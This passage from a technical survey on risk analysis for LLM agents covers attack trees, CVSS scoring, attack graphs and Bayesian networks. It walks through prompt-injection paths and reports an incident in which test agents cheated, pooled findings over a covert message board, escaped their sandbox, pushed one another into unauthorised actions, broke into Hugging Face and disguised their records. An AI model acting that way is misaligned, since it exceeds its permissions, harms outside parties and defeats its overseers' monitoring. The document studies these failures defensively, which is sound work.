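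The tree has an AND gate over two events: the model produces a wrong command, and the command can change the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first event Moderate and the second High, because the agent has unrestricted access to the database. The AND gate takes the lower rating, Moderate, which combines with High damage to give a score of 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the second event falls to Low and the score to 3. Sandboxing doesn't help here, because the agent needs to reach the database to be useful.

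In ISO 21448 terms, the model has a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is a request that depends on business rules the model has not fully understood. The leaf "the model produces a wrong command" covers all such mistakes, including ones nobody has imagined. Its Moderate rating is harder to justify because it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and because the frequency of these mistakes depends on what people ask the model to do, as a detector's miss rate depends on the road.

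The score of 6 also depends on how the method treats damage. The underlying ratings are Moderate damage for accidental corruption of the database and High for deliberate corruption, but MATRA uses the higher rating for both. With the Moderate rating, the accident would score 4 without the control and 2 with it. The tree would be the same, but the accident would rank lower among the developer's priorities.

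### Scores from published vulnerabilities

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use published data instead of expert ratings to analyse a healthcare assistant at the design stage. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, and a coordinating program passes information between the language model, the patients' health records and outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

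They draw three attack-defense trees in which the attacker interferes with medical procedures, leaks health records or blocks access to them. On most paths, the attacker must first gain a foothold, for example by hijacking a clinician's account, and then use it to carry out the attack.

The leaf values come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published flaw that resembles the attack step and use its exploitability score:

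E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors are how remotely the attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to take part. Easier attacks score higher, up to 3.89. An OR gate takes the highest score among its children, and an AND gate takes the lowest, whether or not its children must occur in order. The calculation includes damage only at the top event, so the same stolen account can appear in several trees with the same score.

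The five possible footholds for the prompt-injection path score 3.89 (a hijacked computer), 2.84 (a hijacked account), 2.84 (a malicious user), 2.22 (an intercepted connection) and 2.07 (a stolen access key). The highest of these equals the injection's score, so the path also scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for serious damage to the integrity of medical advice gives 7.49, which rounds up to a CVSS score of 7.5 out of 10.

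Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this mainly to their choice of cases, since most of the attacks are possible over the internet without special privileges and the damage is rated equally severe for each goal. The OR rule also contributes, because one leaf with the maximum score gives its whole gate that score. They consider the changes in score that defenses produce more informative than the scores themselves. They also say that CVSS does not naturally represent some problems of language-model systems, such as agents that get stuck in loops or attacks that run up costs.

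The following table gives their results for defenses on the prompt-injection path. The cost levels run from 1 to 4.

| Defense | Foothold | Injection | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Clean up prompts and separate instructions from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
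| Protect against all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The minimum shows which stage limits the attacker, and therefore where more spending would help. Human approval, the most expensive control, doesn't lower the score in the last row because gaining a foothold is already as hard as the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi still consider it useful as a safeguard for high-impact medical actions.

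The 5.9 for prompt defenses deserves little confidence. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, and moving from low to high multiplies the score by 0.57. A filter that stops one injection in ten would therefore get the same credit as one that stops 99 in 100. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested once they adapted their attacks, so an analyst could reasonably leave the injection score at 3.89.

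The score of 5.3 has a different problem, because the tree requires a foothold in the user's channel before any prompt injection, even an indirect one through an outside knowledge base. An attacker who plants instructions in such a knowledge base doesn't need the user's account, computer or connection, because the assistant fetches the text itself. Protecting all five footholds does nothing against this attacker, whose path still scores 7.5 with Nagaraja and Bahsi's numbers. An unnecessary requirement under an AND gate is thus as dangerous as a missing alternative under an OR gate.

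### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate, but they could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents turned the package service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

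According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet through the package service, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them with previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, all without a human telling them to.

Suppose an analyst had drawn a tree in June with the top event "an agent under test breaks into another company's systems". The agent would have to go beyond its task, reach the internet, get into the company's systems and avoid being stopped in time. The next table compares what happened with what such a tree would probably have contained.

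| What happened | In a tree drawn beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Agents tried to cheat on the test | Yes. Researchers have known this behaviour for at least a decade |
| Agents reached the internet through the package service | Probably. The service itself had internet access |
| Agents used exposed credentials and unknown flaws | Yes, as broad leaves. The test measured how well agents exploit flaws |
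| OpenAI noticed too late | Yes. Failed monitoring is a common leaf |
| Agents in separate sandboxes pooled their findings | Probably not |
| Agents followed instructions from other agents | Probably not |
| Agents altered records of their own actions | Perhaps, for an analyst who did not trust the logs |

These answers benefit from hindsight. In the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". One expert's surprise is only weak evidence of what others would have drawn in their trees, but it suggests that the missing parts were not obvious.

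The pooling of findings matters most, because it changes the structure of the tree and not only its leaves. Suppose that the break-in requires five separate discoveries and that each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An isolated agent must make all five, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. For 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 8 million. If the agents share their discoveries, each discovery needs only one agent out of 1,200 to make it, so each has a probability of

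1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99999,

and the chance of getting all five is still above 0.9999. The real discoveries were not independent or equally difficult, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that.

The tree for isolated agents has an OR gate over the agents at the top and, below it, an AND gate over the five steps for each agent. With a message board, the top gate is an AND over the steps, and each step has an OR gate over the agents. Both trees have the same leaves with the same probabilities. An analyst who used the tree for isolated agents could therefore have listed every step of the attack correctly and still have concluded that it would practically never happen.

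Communication also changed which steps agents were willing to take. METR reports that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. An analyst who assumed that each agent pursued only its own score would have given such steps a low probability. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems might be wrong. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The probability that an agent would take an unauthorised step thus depended on what other agents had written, and a leaf for a single agent omits this dependence.

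An analyst who began with the agents' goals and chose the top event "agent gets a passing score" would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the correct flag was enough to pass and most agents already had it through cheating. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

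Trees that start from harms, like those in MATRA, do not depend on the motive, but the list of harms must include the right one. Van hamme and colleagues take their harms from the assets of the system under analysis, and Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test environment. An analyst who followed the method closely might have listed OpenAI's model weights, credentials and test results, but no other company's servers.

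A revised tree could have included the message board before the attack. OpenAI's timeline dates the first agent message in the package service to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. Its separate technical report also describes the May messages as activity that preceded the incident. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The news did not reach the people deciding whether to resume the tests. A tree would have helped only if someone had been responsible for updating it.

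The July response also shows how leaves that are too narrow can mislead. OpenAI blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service, which happened to erase the message board. It then resumed the tests, and on 8 July agents found another way to reach the internet and another way to leave messages. A tree with a leaf for each known method would have looked safer after the repairs, whereas the broader leaves "agents can communicate" and "agents can reach the internet" would have made it clear that OpenAI had closed particular routes without showing that there were no others.

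Many of the agents involved had tasks that they could not solve. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. An impossible task is a triggering condition in the sense of the previous section, and it is easy to draw as a leaf. Testers can address it without security measures, by removing the broken tasks or letting the agent report that a task has no solution.

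METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which they had to analyse largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small passages in which an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing. The leaves "agent acts" and "monitoring fails" are therefore not independent if the monitoring relies on the agent's own records.

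### Restricting the agent until the list is complete

Developers can restrict what the agent can do until the tree covers it, instead of extending the tree to cover every possible action. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends part of this approach. Because nobody can anticipate every misuse or unexpected behaviour, it says developers should decide which actions the system must never take, give the system only the access it needs, and allow outside calls only to approved destinations. It also warns against dismissing unlikely failures, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product.

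Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, go further and aim for guarantees. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can only list events, change an event and send an e-mail. Even this agent can do harm without an attacker. If a user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent can move the meeting and tell the user's colleagues why.

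Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to work out what the agent must and must not do, and turn the results into rules that a program can check. One rule makes the details of an event private to its attendees, along with any information derived from them, so no e-mail may carry them to anyone else. Another requires an e-mail to every attendee after each change. They sort the agent's possible actions into four groups:

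- the software blocks some actions outright, such as passing private data to the e-mail tool;
- it requires others, such as notifying the attendees;
- it allows some without asking, such as the first notification after a change;
- it asks the user about the rest, for example whether an e-mail may include a private detail.

A separate program checks each tool call before it takes effect, so the outcome does not depend on the model following instructions. The program needs to know which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose adding this information as labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

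These rules handle both free text and long sequences. In a tree for the leaked appointment, the leaf "private data reaches the e-mail tool" covers every sequence of calls that ends that way, however the agent words the message. If the check works, the leaf has probability 0. The analyst doesn't need to guess what the model will do, because data can leave only through the tools, and the developer chooses which tools the agent has.

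Doshi and colleagues tested a mathematical model of the calendar agent with Alloy, a program that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. The rules still allowed useful runs, such as creating an event, moving it and informing the attendees. The researchers tested only a model with three tools and had not yet built the program that intercepts the calls. The guarantee also requires correct labels, which a tool from an outside supplier might not have.

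Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already denied its agents internet access and blocked communication between most of them. The package service was a permitted tool with a narrow purpose, but it also stored text that other agents could read, and it could make requests to the internet. The tree must therefore include everything a permitted tool can do, not only its intended use. When agents are restricted, the tree's completeness depends on how well it covers the software that confines them, rather than everything the agents might do. That software is much smaller and people can inspect it, but agents that find unknown flaws may find them there too. The leaf "the check fails" therefore needs a probability above 0, which should rise with the agent's skill.

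Restriction also makes the agent less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept this but do not measure it, and they plan to study the trade-off later. One cautious policy they mention forbids e-mail once the agent has listed the events in the calendar. Of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten calls with three tools, 6,144 obey this rule. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict and then notify the attendees, so the rule excludes the sequences that do the job. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the e-mail, which they suggest as a more flexible option, would keep the agent more useful.

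The booking platform has the same problem. An agent with a read-only database account cannot cancel paid bookings by mistake, but it also cannot cancel unpaid ones when the developer asks. Van hamme and colleagues mention the alternative of having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent. The agent then keeps its function, but the developer has to read the commands carefully enough to notice a missing condition. Doshi and colleagues want confirmation only for actions that could cause a real loss, because people who receive too many requests get used to approving them.

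Restricting tools limits a general agent more than a specialized one. A calendar agent loses little from having only three tools, because its job requires no more. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a single task, since it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that is supposed to do anything. OpenClaw's command tool counts as one tool, but its input can be any program, so an allow-list of tools that includes it excludes almost nothing. The developer can restrict the commands as well, but each restriction takes away something that a general assistant is meant to do. OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure the ability to find and exploit flaws, so it could not take that ability away and had to rely on the sandbox for containment.

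## Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the states or conditions a system can be in and the attacker actions that lead from one to another. Kordy and colleagues trace the term to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. Analysts mostly draw attack trees by hand, whereas tools usually generate attack graphs. Much of what confines an agent is recorded in network rules, file permissions and lists of installed software, which a program can read.

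### From configuration to graph

The tool takes a detailed description of the system, a set of attack templates and a profile of the attacker. The description covers the machines or components, the connections between them, their software and each account's permissions. A template describes a known exploit in general form, with its preconditions and effects. For example, an attacker who can reach a web server running a flawed program can then run commands on that server. The profile lists what the attacker has at the start, such as an internet connection or an employee's account. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a method that fits the templates to a particular network using configuration data and scanner results.

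MulVAL, an open-source tool from 2005, represents the system as facts and the templates as rules. In an example from *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), one fact records that the server webServer01 has a particular published flaw in its web software. Each rule has a list of conditions and a conclusion. The tool applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. *Advanced Metering Infrastructures* (2021), on networks of smart electricity meters, requires the result to include every possible attack and leave out states from which the attacker cannot reach the goal.

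The analyst therefore supplies individual steps, which the tool combines into a graph of every path to the goal that the facts and rules allow. This includes long paths that the analyst might not have thought of.

### One foothold, two goals and a loop

Suppose the company's e-mail agent can still query the customer database. One employee's workstation runs the payment program, and the employee also edits the agent's instructions there. An attacker who can only send e-mails to the company wants to read the records or to make a false payment. Six exploits are available:

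| Exploit | Precondition | Effect | In the tree for the records | In the tree for the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by e-mail | can e-mail the company | controls the agent | yes | yes |
| Phishing e-mail | can e-mail the company | controls the workstation | yes | yes |
| Agent sends the employee an infected file | controls the agent | controls the workstation | no | yes |
| Change the agent's instructions | controls the workstation | controls the agent | yes | no |
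| Agent queries the database | controls the agent | has the records | yes | no |
| Approve a payment | controls the workstation | has made the payment | no | yes |

The attack graph has 11 nodes, one for each of the six exploits and five conditions. "Controls the agent" is a single node with two arrows in and two arrows out. One outgoing arrow leads to the records, and the other leads through the infected file to the workstation and the payment. The graph contains a loop because the agent and the workstation each give access to the other.

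A tree has one top event, so the analyst needs two trees. They have four leaves each, and the prompt injection and the phishing e-mail appear in both. The formulas are

records = query AND (injection OR (phishing AND change instructions))

payment = approve AND (phishing OR (injection AND infected file)).

Allowing branches to share leaves would remove the duplicates but not the loop. Since no path in a tree or a directed acyclic graph may return to its start, the analyst must cut the loop at a different place for each goal. In the tree for the records, the attacker can take control of the agent in two ways. In the tree for the payment, control of the agent matters only to an attacker who doesn't yet have the workstation, so the injection is the only way left to gain it. The two trees need different versions of a condition that the graph represents with one node.

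The loop also affects which defenses work. Even if the company blocks every injection, the records are still exposed, because an attacker who phishes an employee can control the agent from that employee's workstation. An analyst who asked only how someone might trick the agent could easily miss this branch. The tool includes it because the workstation has permission to change the agent's instructions.

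### State graphs and dependency graphs

The graph above is a dependency graph. Its nodes are individual conditions and exploits, and an exploit becomes available when all its preconditions hold. In a state graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment, and each arrow is an exploit that changes it. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack in a state graph as a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and ends in one where the intruder has succeeded.

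The company's state graph has nine states. The attacker either lacks the agent, controls it, or controls it and has the records. The workstation and the payment have the same three possibilities, which gives 3 × 3 combinations. Each further system of the same kind triples the number of states. Suppose there are ten systems, each with its own goal, a way in from outside and a way into each of the other nine. The state graph then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, while the dependency graph has 131 nodes. A proper tree for just one of the ten goals has to list 986,410 routes.

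*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) points out that a state graph can contain many paths that differ only in the order of the steps. Dependency graphs avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses what they have gained. If control of the agent lasts, it doesn't matter whether the attacker gained it before or after the workstation, so the tool can record each condition once and never has to backtrack. The graph then grows polynomially with the number of vulnerabilities and connected pairs of hosts. However, the number of routes through the graph is as large as before, so a tool that lists them one by one loses the advantage.

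Real attackers can lose what they have gained. An exploit may crash the server that the next step needs, or the defender may reset a password. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, the agents under test lost their message board. A monotone graph errs on the safe side because it can include a path that would fail in practice but doesn't omit one that would work. Lenin's model of an attacker with unlimited retries has the same bias. However, a monotone graph doesn't show the benefit of recovery, so a company that resets the agent's instructions every night has the same graph as one that never does.

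### Which assumptions remain

Attack graphs don't assume that an attack is a set of steps fixed in advance. In a state graph, the attacker can choose any available exploit after seeing how the last one turned out. Konsta and colleagues note that the graph can also contain a loop for an attacker who keeps repeating a failed action. An analyst who adds costs and success probabilities to the arrows gets a Markov decision process that can include retries. A dependency graph shows which steps must come before others, but not which step the attacker will choose.

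An attack graph, like a tree's structure function, needs no probabilities. Analysts often add them with Bayesian networks, and then have the same trouble as with trees when success rates change as the attacker learns. Conditions are still yes or no, so analysts must treat a partly effective filter as either present or absent. Attack graphs assume less independence than trees because they show when two goals depend on the same foothold. But they don't show that two agents share a weakness because they run on the same model, unless someone adds that as a fact.

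The list must still be complete, but it contains exploits instead of whole attacks. It is easier to write because each template covers one step and applies to every machine that fits it. If a template is missing, the graph omits every path that uses it, and the tool gives no warning.

Researchers now use language models to lengthen the list. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o write rules for MulVAL, and gives the resulting graph to an agent that tests networks for weaknesses. *GARAGE* (2026) has models draw whole attack graphs for cars. In one of its best cases, the graph contains the two known attack paths and further ways into the car. So a model can suggest steps, but someone still has to check that the additional ones work.

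Generating a graph also requires details that are often missing until late in development. A designer can draw a tree before any software exists, as Nagaraja and Bahsi did for their healthcare assistant, but cannot yet supply version numbers, firewall rules or account permissions. By the time these are settled, changing the architecture is expensive. They also keep changing afterward, so the company has to regenerate the graph after each update.

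### Graphs of agents and their tools

Gandhi and colleagues extend MulVAL to applications made of several language-model agents. Their facts record which agent takes the user's input, which agents pass data to each other, which ones use the internet and which model each runs on. Others record known weaknesses of each model and missing safeguards. One rule marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a matching weakness and nothing cleans up the input.

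The researchers applied the tool to two small applications. In the first, three agents plan a trip, and the attacker steers the traveller to a dangerous place. The graph has 18 nodes, consisting of twelve facts, three rules and three conditions that the attacker gains one after another. The second application answers e-mails, and the attacker uses it to extract information from the mailbox. The graphs contained every attack that the researchers staged, all of which followed rules they had written themselves. The test therefore shows that an attack graph can represent such attacks, but it does not show that the tool can find new ones. The researchers left the tool's performance on larger applications to future work.

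The trip planner also shows how much depends on the rules. Its second agent reads web pages, but the rule for misusing that agent requires the attacker to have tricked the first agent already. The rules therefore cannot produce an attack in which the second agent finds a malicious page through an ordinary search. If the developer adds an input filter, the fact "filter missing" is removed and the whole attack disappears from the graph, although an adaptive attacker might still get past the filter. The list of known weaknesses had 44 records covering 37 model versions, so an agent running on a newer model would have an empty graph until someone recorded a weakness for that model.

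*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from source code instead of an analyst's description. The program reads Python code written with any of five common agent frameworks and builds a graph of the agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and approval rules. Arrows mark every transfer of control or data that the code permits, including every call that the model could make. The graph contains no exploits, so it is not a full attack graph, but it can show whether text in a prompt can reach a sensitive tool, which is an attacker's main question.

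They ran the program on 5,399 projects from GitHub. The median graph had 208 nodes, the largest had 3,370, and the median analysis took 14 seconds. The program flagged 238 projects in which a prompt could influence a sensitive action, most often sending data out. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reports against the source code and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed, but the program had overestimated the danger of the tool at its end, for example because the tool could only read a file.

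They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks that the program had missed. At that rate, the program can miss a large share of all risks. If it reported 100 agents and left 1,000 unreported, for example, these rates would mean 73 risks found and 90 missed. Common causes of the misses were tools wrapped in the developer's own code and tools attached only at run time.

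General assistants such as OpenClaw are outside that program's scope. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) builds a graph for OpenClaw from its code, configuration, prompt templates and tool descriptions. It adds arrows for what happens while the agent runs, then uses a set of rules to search the graph for attack paths.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest graph of tool connections. It simulated 30 services, including e-mail, shared documents and payments, with a total of 914 tools. A language model listed each tool's preconditions, effects and possible harms. An arrow leads from one tool to another if an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share it, but reading a document doesn't give permission to share it. The graph has 29,367 arrows, about 3.5% of all possible pairs.

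An average of 32 tools lead into each tool, so there are far too many paths to list. Jung and colleagues start from a tool that could cause a particular harm and follow random arrows backwards for up to 12 steps. A language model then writes a harmless-looking user request that might lead an agent along this path, and they run the agent on it. They need this test because an arrow guarantees only one of a tool's preconditions. If the agent gets stuck, they add the missing precondition to the graph and rebuild the earlier steps. Of these repaired paths, 15.5% went on to cause harm.

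Across four agents, 19.2% of the scenarios from the graph led to harm, compared with 10.5% for an earlier method that has a language model propose the chain of tools. The scenarios from the graph also used 41.5% of the tools, compared with 13.9%. The advantage was less clear for Claude Opus 4.8, where 19 of 250 scenarios from the graph led to harm against 15 for the earlier method, a gap too small to rely on after a single run. Language models simulated the services and judged the harm. The reported rates count only cases where both judges agreed there was harm, and accepting either judge's verdict would have raised them by 15 to 30 percentage points.

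### Paths that analysts missed

None of these studies compares a generated graph with trees that analysts drew for the same system. Gandhi and colleagues compare their graphs with staged attacks, Wang and colleagues with other programs, and Jung and colleagues with chains proposed by language models. The last comes closest to a comparison with analysts, who probably share the language models' weakness of suggesting familiar combinations of tools.

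Attack graphs have been used for longer on company networks. Many companies manage accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, and the tool BloodHound reads the permissions from it and draws the chains of permissions that lead from an ordinary account to an administrator's. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), this kind of analysis has become standard practice. Its popularity suggests that administrators find chains they had not noticed, but it doesn't show how many of those chains a careful analyst would have included in an attack tree.

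An attack tree can in principle be compared with a model of the system. In *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks*, Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues define a missing attack as a path that works in the model but that the tree doesn't cover. In their example, a burglar has to get through a door and switch off an alarm. An analyst whose own alarm can be switched off only from outside may draw a tree in which the burglar switches off the alarm before entering, and so miss a burglar who enters first and then has a short time to switch it off. They prove that checking whether a tree covers a given attack is NP-complete, and that finding any missing attack is probably harder still. They implemented only the first check.

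Whether an attack is missing in this sense depends on the system model, which is itself incomplete. A graph generated from OpenAI's network rules before the Hugging Face break-in would have included the package service's connection to the internet. It would have included the message board only if a rule treated any place where one agent can write and another can read as a channel. Wang and colleagues' program has such a rule, but only for shared memory that the developer declares in the agent's code. The exposed credentials and unknown flaws at Hugging Face were not in OpenAI's configuration.

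Attack trees can also include attacks that generated attack graphs lack, such as bribery in Schneier's tree for opening a safe, because scanners don't collect data on which employees would accept a bribe.

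## Bayesian networks

Analysts who add probabilities to an attack graph often turn it into a Bayesian network, and they can do the same with a fault tree or an attack tree. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable, such as "the attacker has the password", and arrows lead to it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values.

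The tables together fix the probability of any complete set of outcomes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

To find the probability of a single event, the analyst adds up all the outcomes in which it happens.

### From gates to tables

Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, show how to translate a fault tree into a Bayesian network gate by gate. Each leaf becomes a node without parents and keeps its probability. A leaf that occurs in several places becomes one node with several outgoing arrows. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs. Its conditional probability table contains only zeros and ones, set by the gate's Boolean rule.

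In the customer-records tree, the password, the injection and getting the data out become parentless nodes with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The AND gate becomes the node "injection route succeeds", and the OR gate becomes "attacker has the records". The network gives a probability of 0.235 that the attacker has the records, the same as the tree. The network also handles the encrypted database correctly, where one administrator's password provides both the entry and the key, because the password is a single node. A binary decision diagram handles that case correctly too, so the network has no advantage in these two examples.

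It becomes more expressive when the analyst changes the tables. Suppose the company's security staff notice one outgoing transfer in ten and cut it off:

| Injection works | Data gets out | Route succeeds, AND gate | Route succeeds, soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.9 |

The top event's probability falls from 0.235 to 0.222. Portinale and Bobbio use soft gates for an industrial controller with three processing channels, a majority voter, and two power supplies. In the fault tree, the controller is certain to fail if both supplies do. If it can borrow a spare supply that is free 30% of the time, its probability of failing in that case is 0.7. They also add a leak probability of 0.0001, the chance that the controller fails for a reason missing from the model.

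Variables can have more than two values. A power supply may work, be dead, or deliver too high a voltage, which damages a processor two times in three. If both supplies deliver too high a voltage, the processor fails with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89. A fault tree needs separate leaves for "dead" and "too high a voltage", plus a non-standard gate to prevent both from being true of the same supply.

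Analysts can also use a network to work backwards from an event to its likely causes. If the company learns that someone has read its records, the probability that the password was stolen rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.235 = 0.43, and the probability that the injection worked rises from 0.3 to 0.70. If the logs then show that nobody stole the password, the injection must have worked. If they show that somebody did, the probability that the injection worked drops back to 0.3, because the theft already explains the loss. In Portinale and Bobbio's controller, an input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than an output unit after 400,000 hours (0.106 against 0.093). Once the whole controller has failed, the output unit is more likely to be faulty (0.204 against 0.172), because the inputs have more backup. An engineer should therefore check the outputs first.

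A tree can imitate much of this. The soft gate in the table is an AND gate with a third leaf, "staff don't notice", that has probability 0.9. An analyst can convert any network of yes/no variables into a Boolean formula over independent leaves by adding one leaf for each row of each table, though the formula may need NOT gates. Portinale and Bobbio's claim that a fault tree cannot model a power supply that damages the processors is therefore too strong. But such a formula soon becomes hard to read, while the network shows the dependence as an arrow that readers can see and question.

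### Two detectors in glare

The difference matters most when redundant parts share a cause. Suppose a car has two detectors, and the system misses a pedestrian only if both do. Each detector misses with probability 0.2 in glare and 0.001 otherwise, and there is glare 5% of the time. A detector's average miss rate is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.011.

An analyst who enters this average at two independent leaves under an AND gate gets 0.011² = 0.00012.

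The network has a node for glare with an arrow to each detector. Given the glare, the detectors err independently, so

P(both miss) = 0.05 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.001² = 0.0020,

which is about 17 times more. The average miss rate was correct, but it hides the fact that the misses happen together. If one detector has missed, there is a 91% chance of glare and an 18% chance that the other has missed as well.

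Adding more copies of the same detector makes the tree's error worse. With three detectors, a tree with independent leaves gives a probability of about 0.0000013 that all of them miss, while the network gives 0.0004, about 300 times more. In the two-detector case, replacing one detector with a sensor that has the same average miss rate but is unaffected by glare lowers the true probability to 0.00012, which matches the tree's figure.

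A fault tree can give the right answer here. The analyst draws "glare" as a leaf shared by both branches and gives each detector two further leaves, one for a miss caused by glare (0.199) and one for a miss from any other cause (0.001). A method that accounts for shared leaves then gives 0.0020. The earlier error came from leaving out the common cause, not from the AND gate, and the tree's notation does not lead the analyst to ask what the two leaves have in common. A network does not guarantee that the analyst will ask either, since a network without the glare node also gives 0.00012.

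### Objects that nobody listed

Gansch, an engineer at Bosch, and Adee go further and argue that fault trees suit autonomous vehicles badly. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish three things that a safety model may be unsure about:

- Aleatory uncertainty is randomness within the model, such as whether the next object will be a car or a pedestrian.
- Epistemic uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, such as a classifier's exact error rate, and more testing reduces it.
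- Ontological uncertainty is ignorance of something that the model leaves out altogether, such as a kind of object that no engineer thought of.

A fault tree has probabilities for the first. Gansch and Adee call it "challenging" to include the other two explicitly, because the gates are deterministic, so a cause either produces its effect or does not. They also object that a method built around failures has little room for human factors or the limits of normal performance. This objection is weaker because the *Fault Tree Handbook* already allowed for parts that cause harm while working as built.

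Their alternative combines a Bayesian network with evidence theory, which lets an analyst assign probability to a set of answers without dividing it among them. In their example, a camera system meets a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and an unknown object with probability 0.1. Its output may be "car", "pedestrian" or "none". Besides these three outputs, the probability table has a "car or pedestrian" column for cases in which the engineers don't know which of the two labels the system would give. This share is 5% when the object is a car and 5% when it is a pedestrian.

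The separation helps engineers decide what to do next. They can lower the probabilities in the fourth column by testing the classifier, but they can lower the probability of the unknown state only by studying the roads and extending the list of objects. They can also use the network to calculate how often the object is unknown when the output is "none". The paper's figures give a range of 63% to 66% rather than an exact value, because the printed row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1.

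This result depends on the 0.1, which is an assumption. If unknown objects make up 1% of what the camera encounters, the share of "none" outputs that conceal one falls to about 14%. Test drivers could get a rough rate for roads like the test roads by counting how often they meet a kind of object for the first time. That rate wouldn't cover other surprises, such as a new way for the camera to fail, because the unknown state belongs only to the variable "object". Portinale and Bobbio's leak probability covers every omitted cause, but nobody can measure it for a system that has never been in use. Like the leaf "some other way" in an attack tree, both numbers keep the omission visible in the result but don't show how large it is.

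### Observing and intervening

An ordinary Bayesian network may not show safety engineers what will happen if they change something, because an arrow from glare to detector and an arrow from detector to glare can describe the same data equally well. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from cause to effect, so the analyst can calculate the effect of an intervention, which Judea Pearl, who developed the theory, writes as do(X = x). The calculation removes the arrows into X because the engineer has set its value, so its usual causes no longer affect it.

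Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, propose that experts draw the arrows and that data supply the probabilities. Their simplest case is a camera whose miss rate depends on the weather and on how bright the image is, while the weather also affects the brightness. Their probabilities give these miss rates:

| Brightness | Miss rate when images happen to be this bright | Miss rate if software makes all images this bright |
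|---|---|---|
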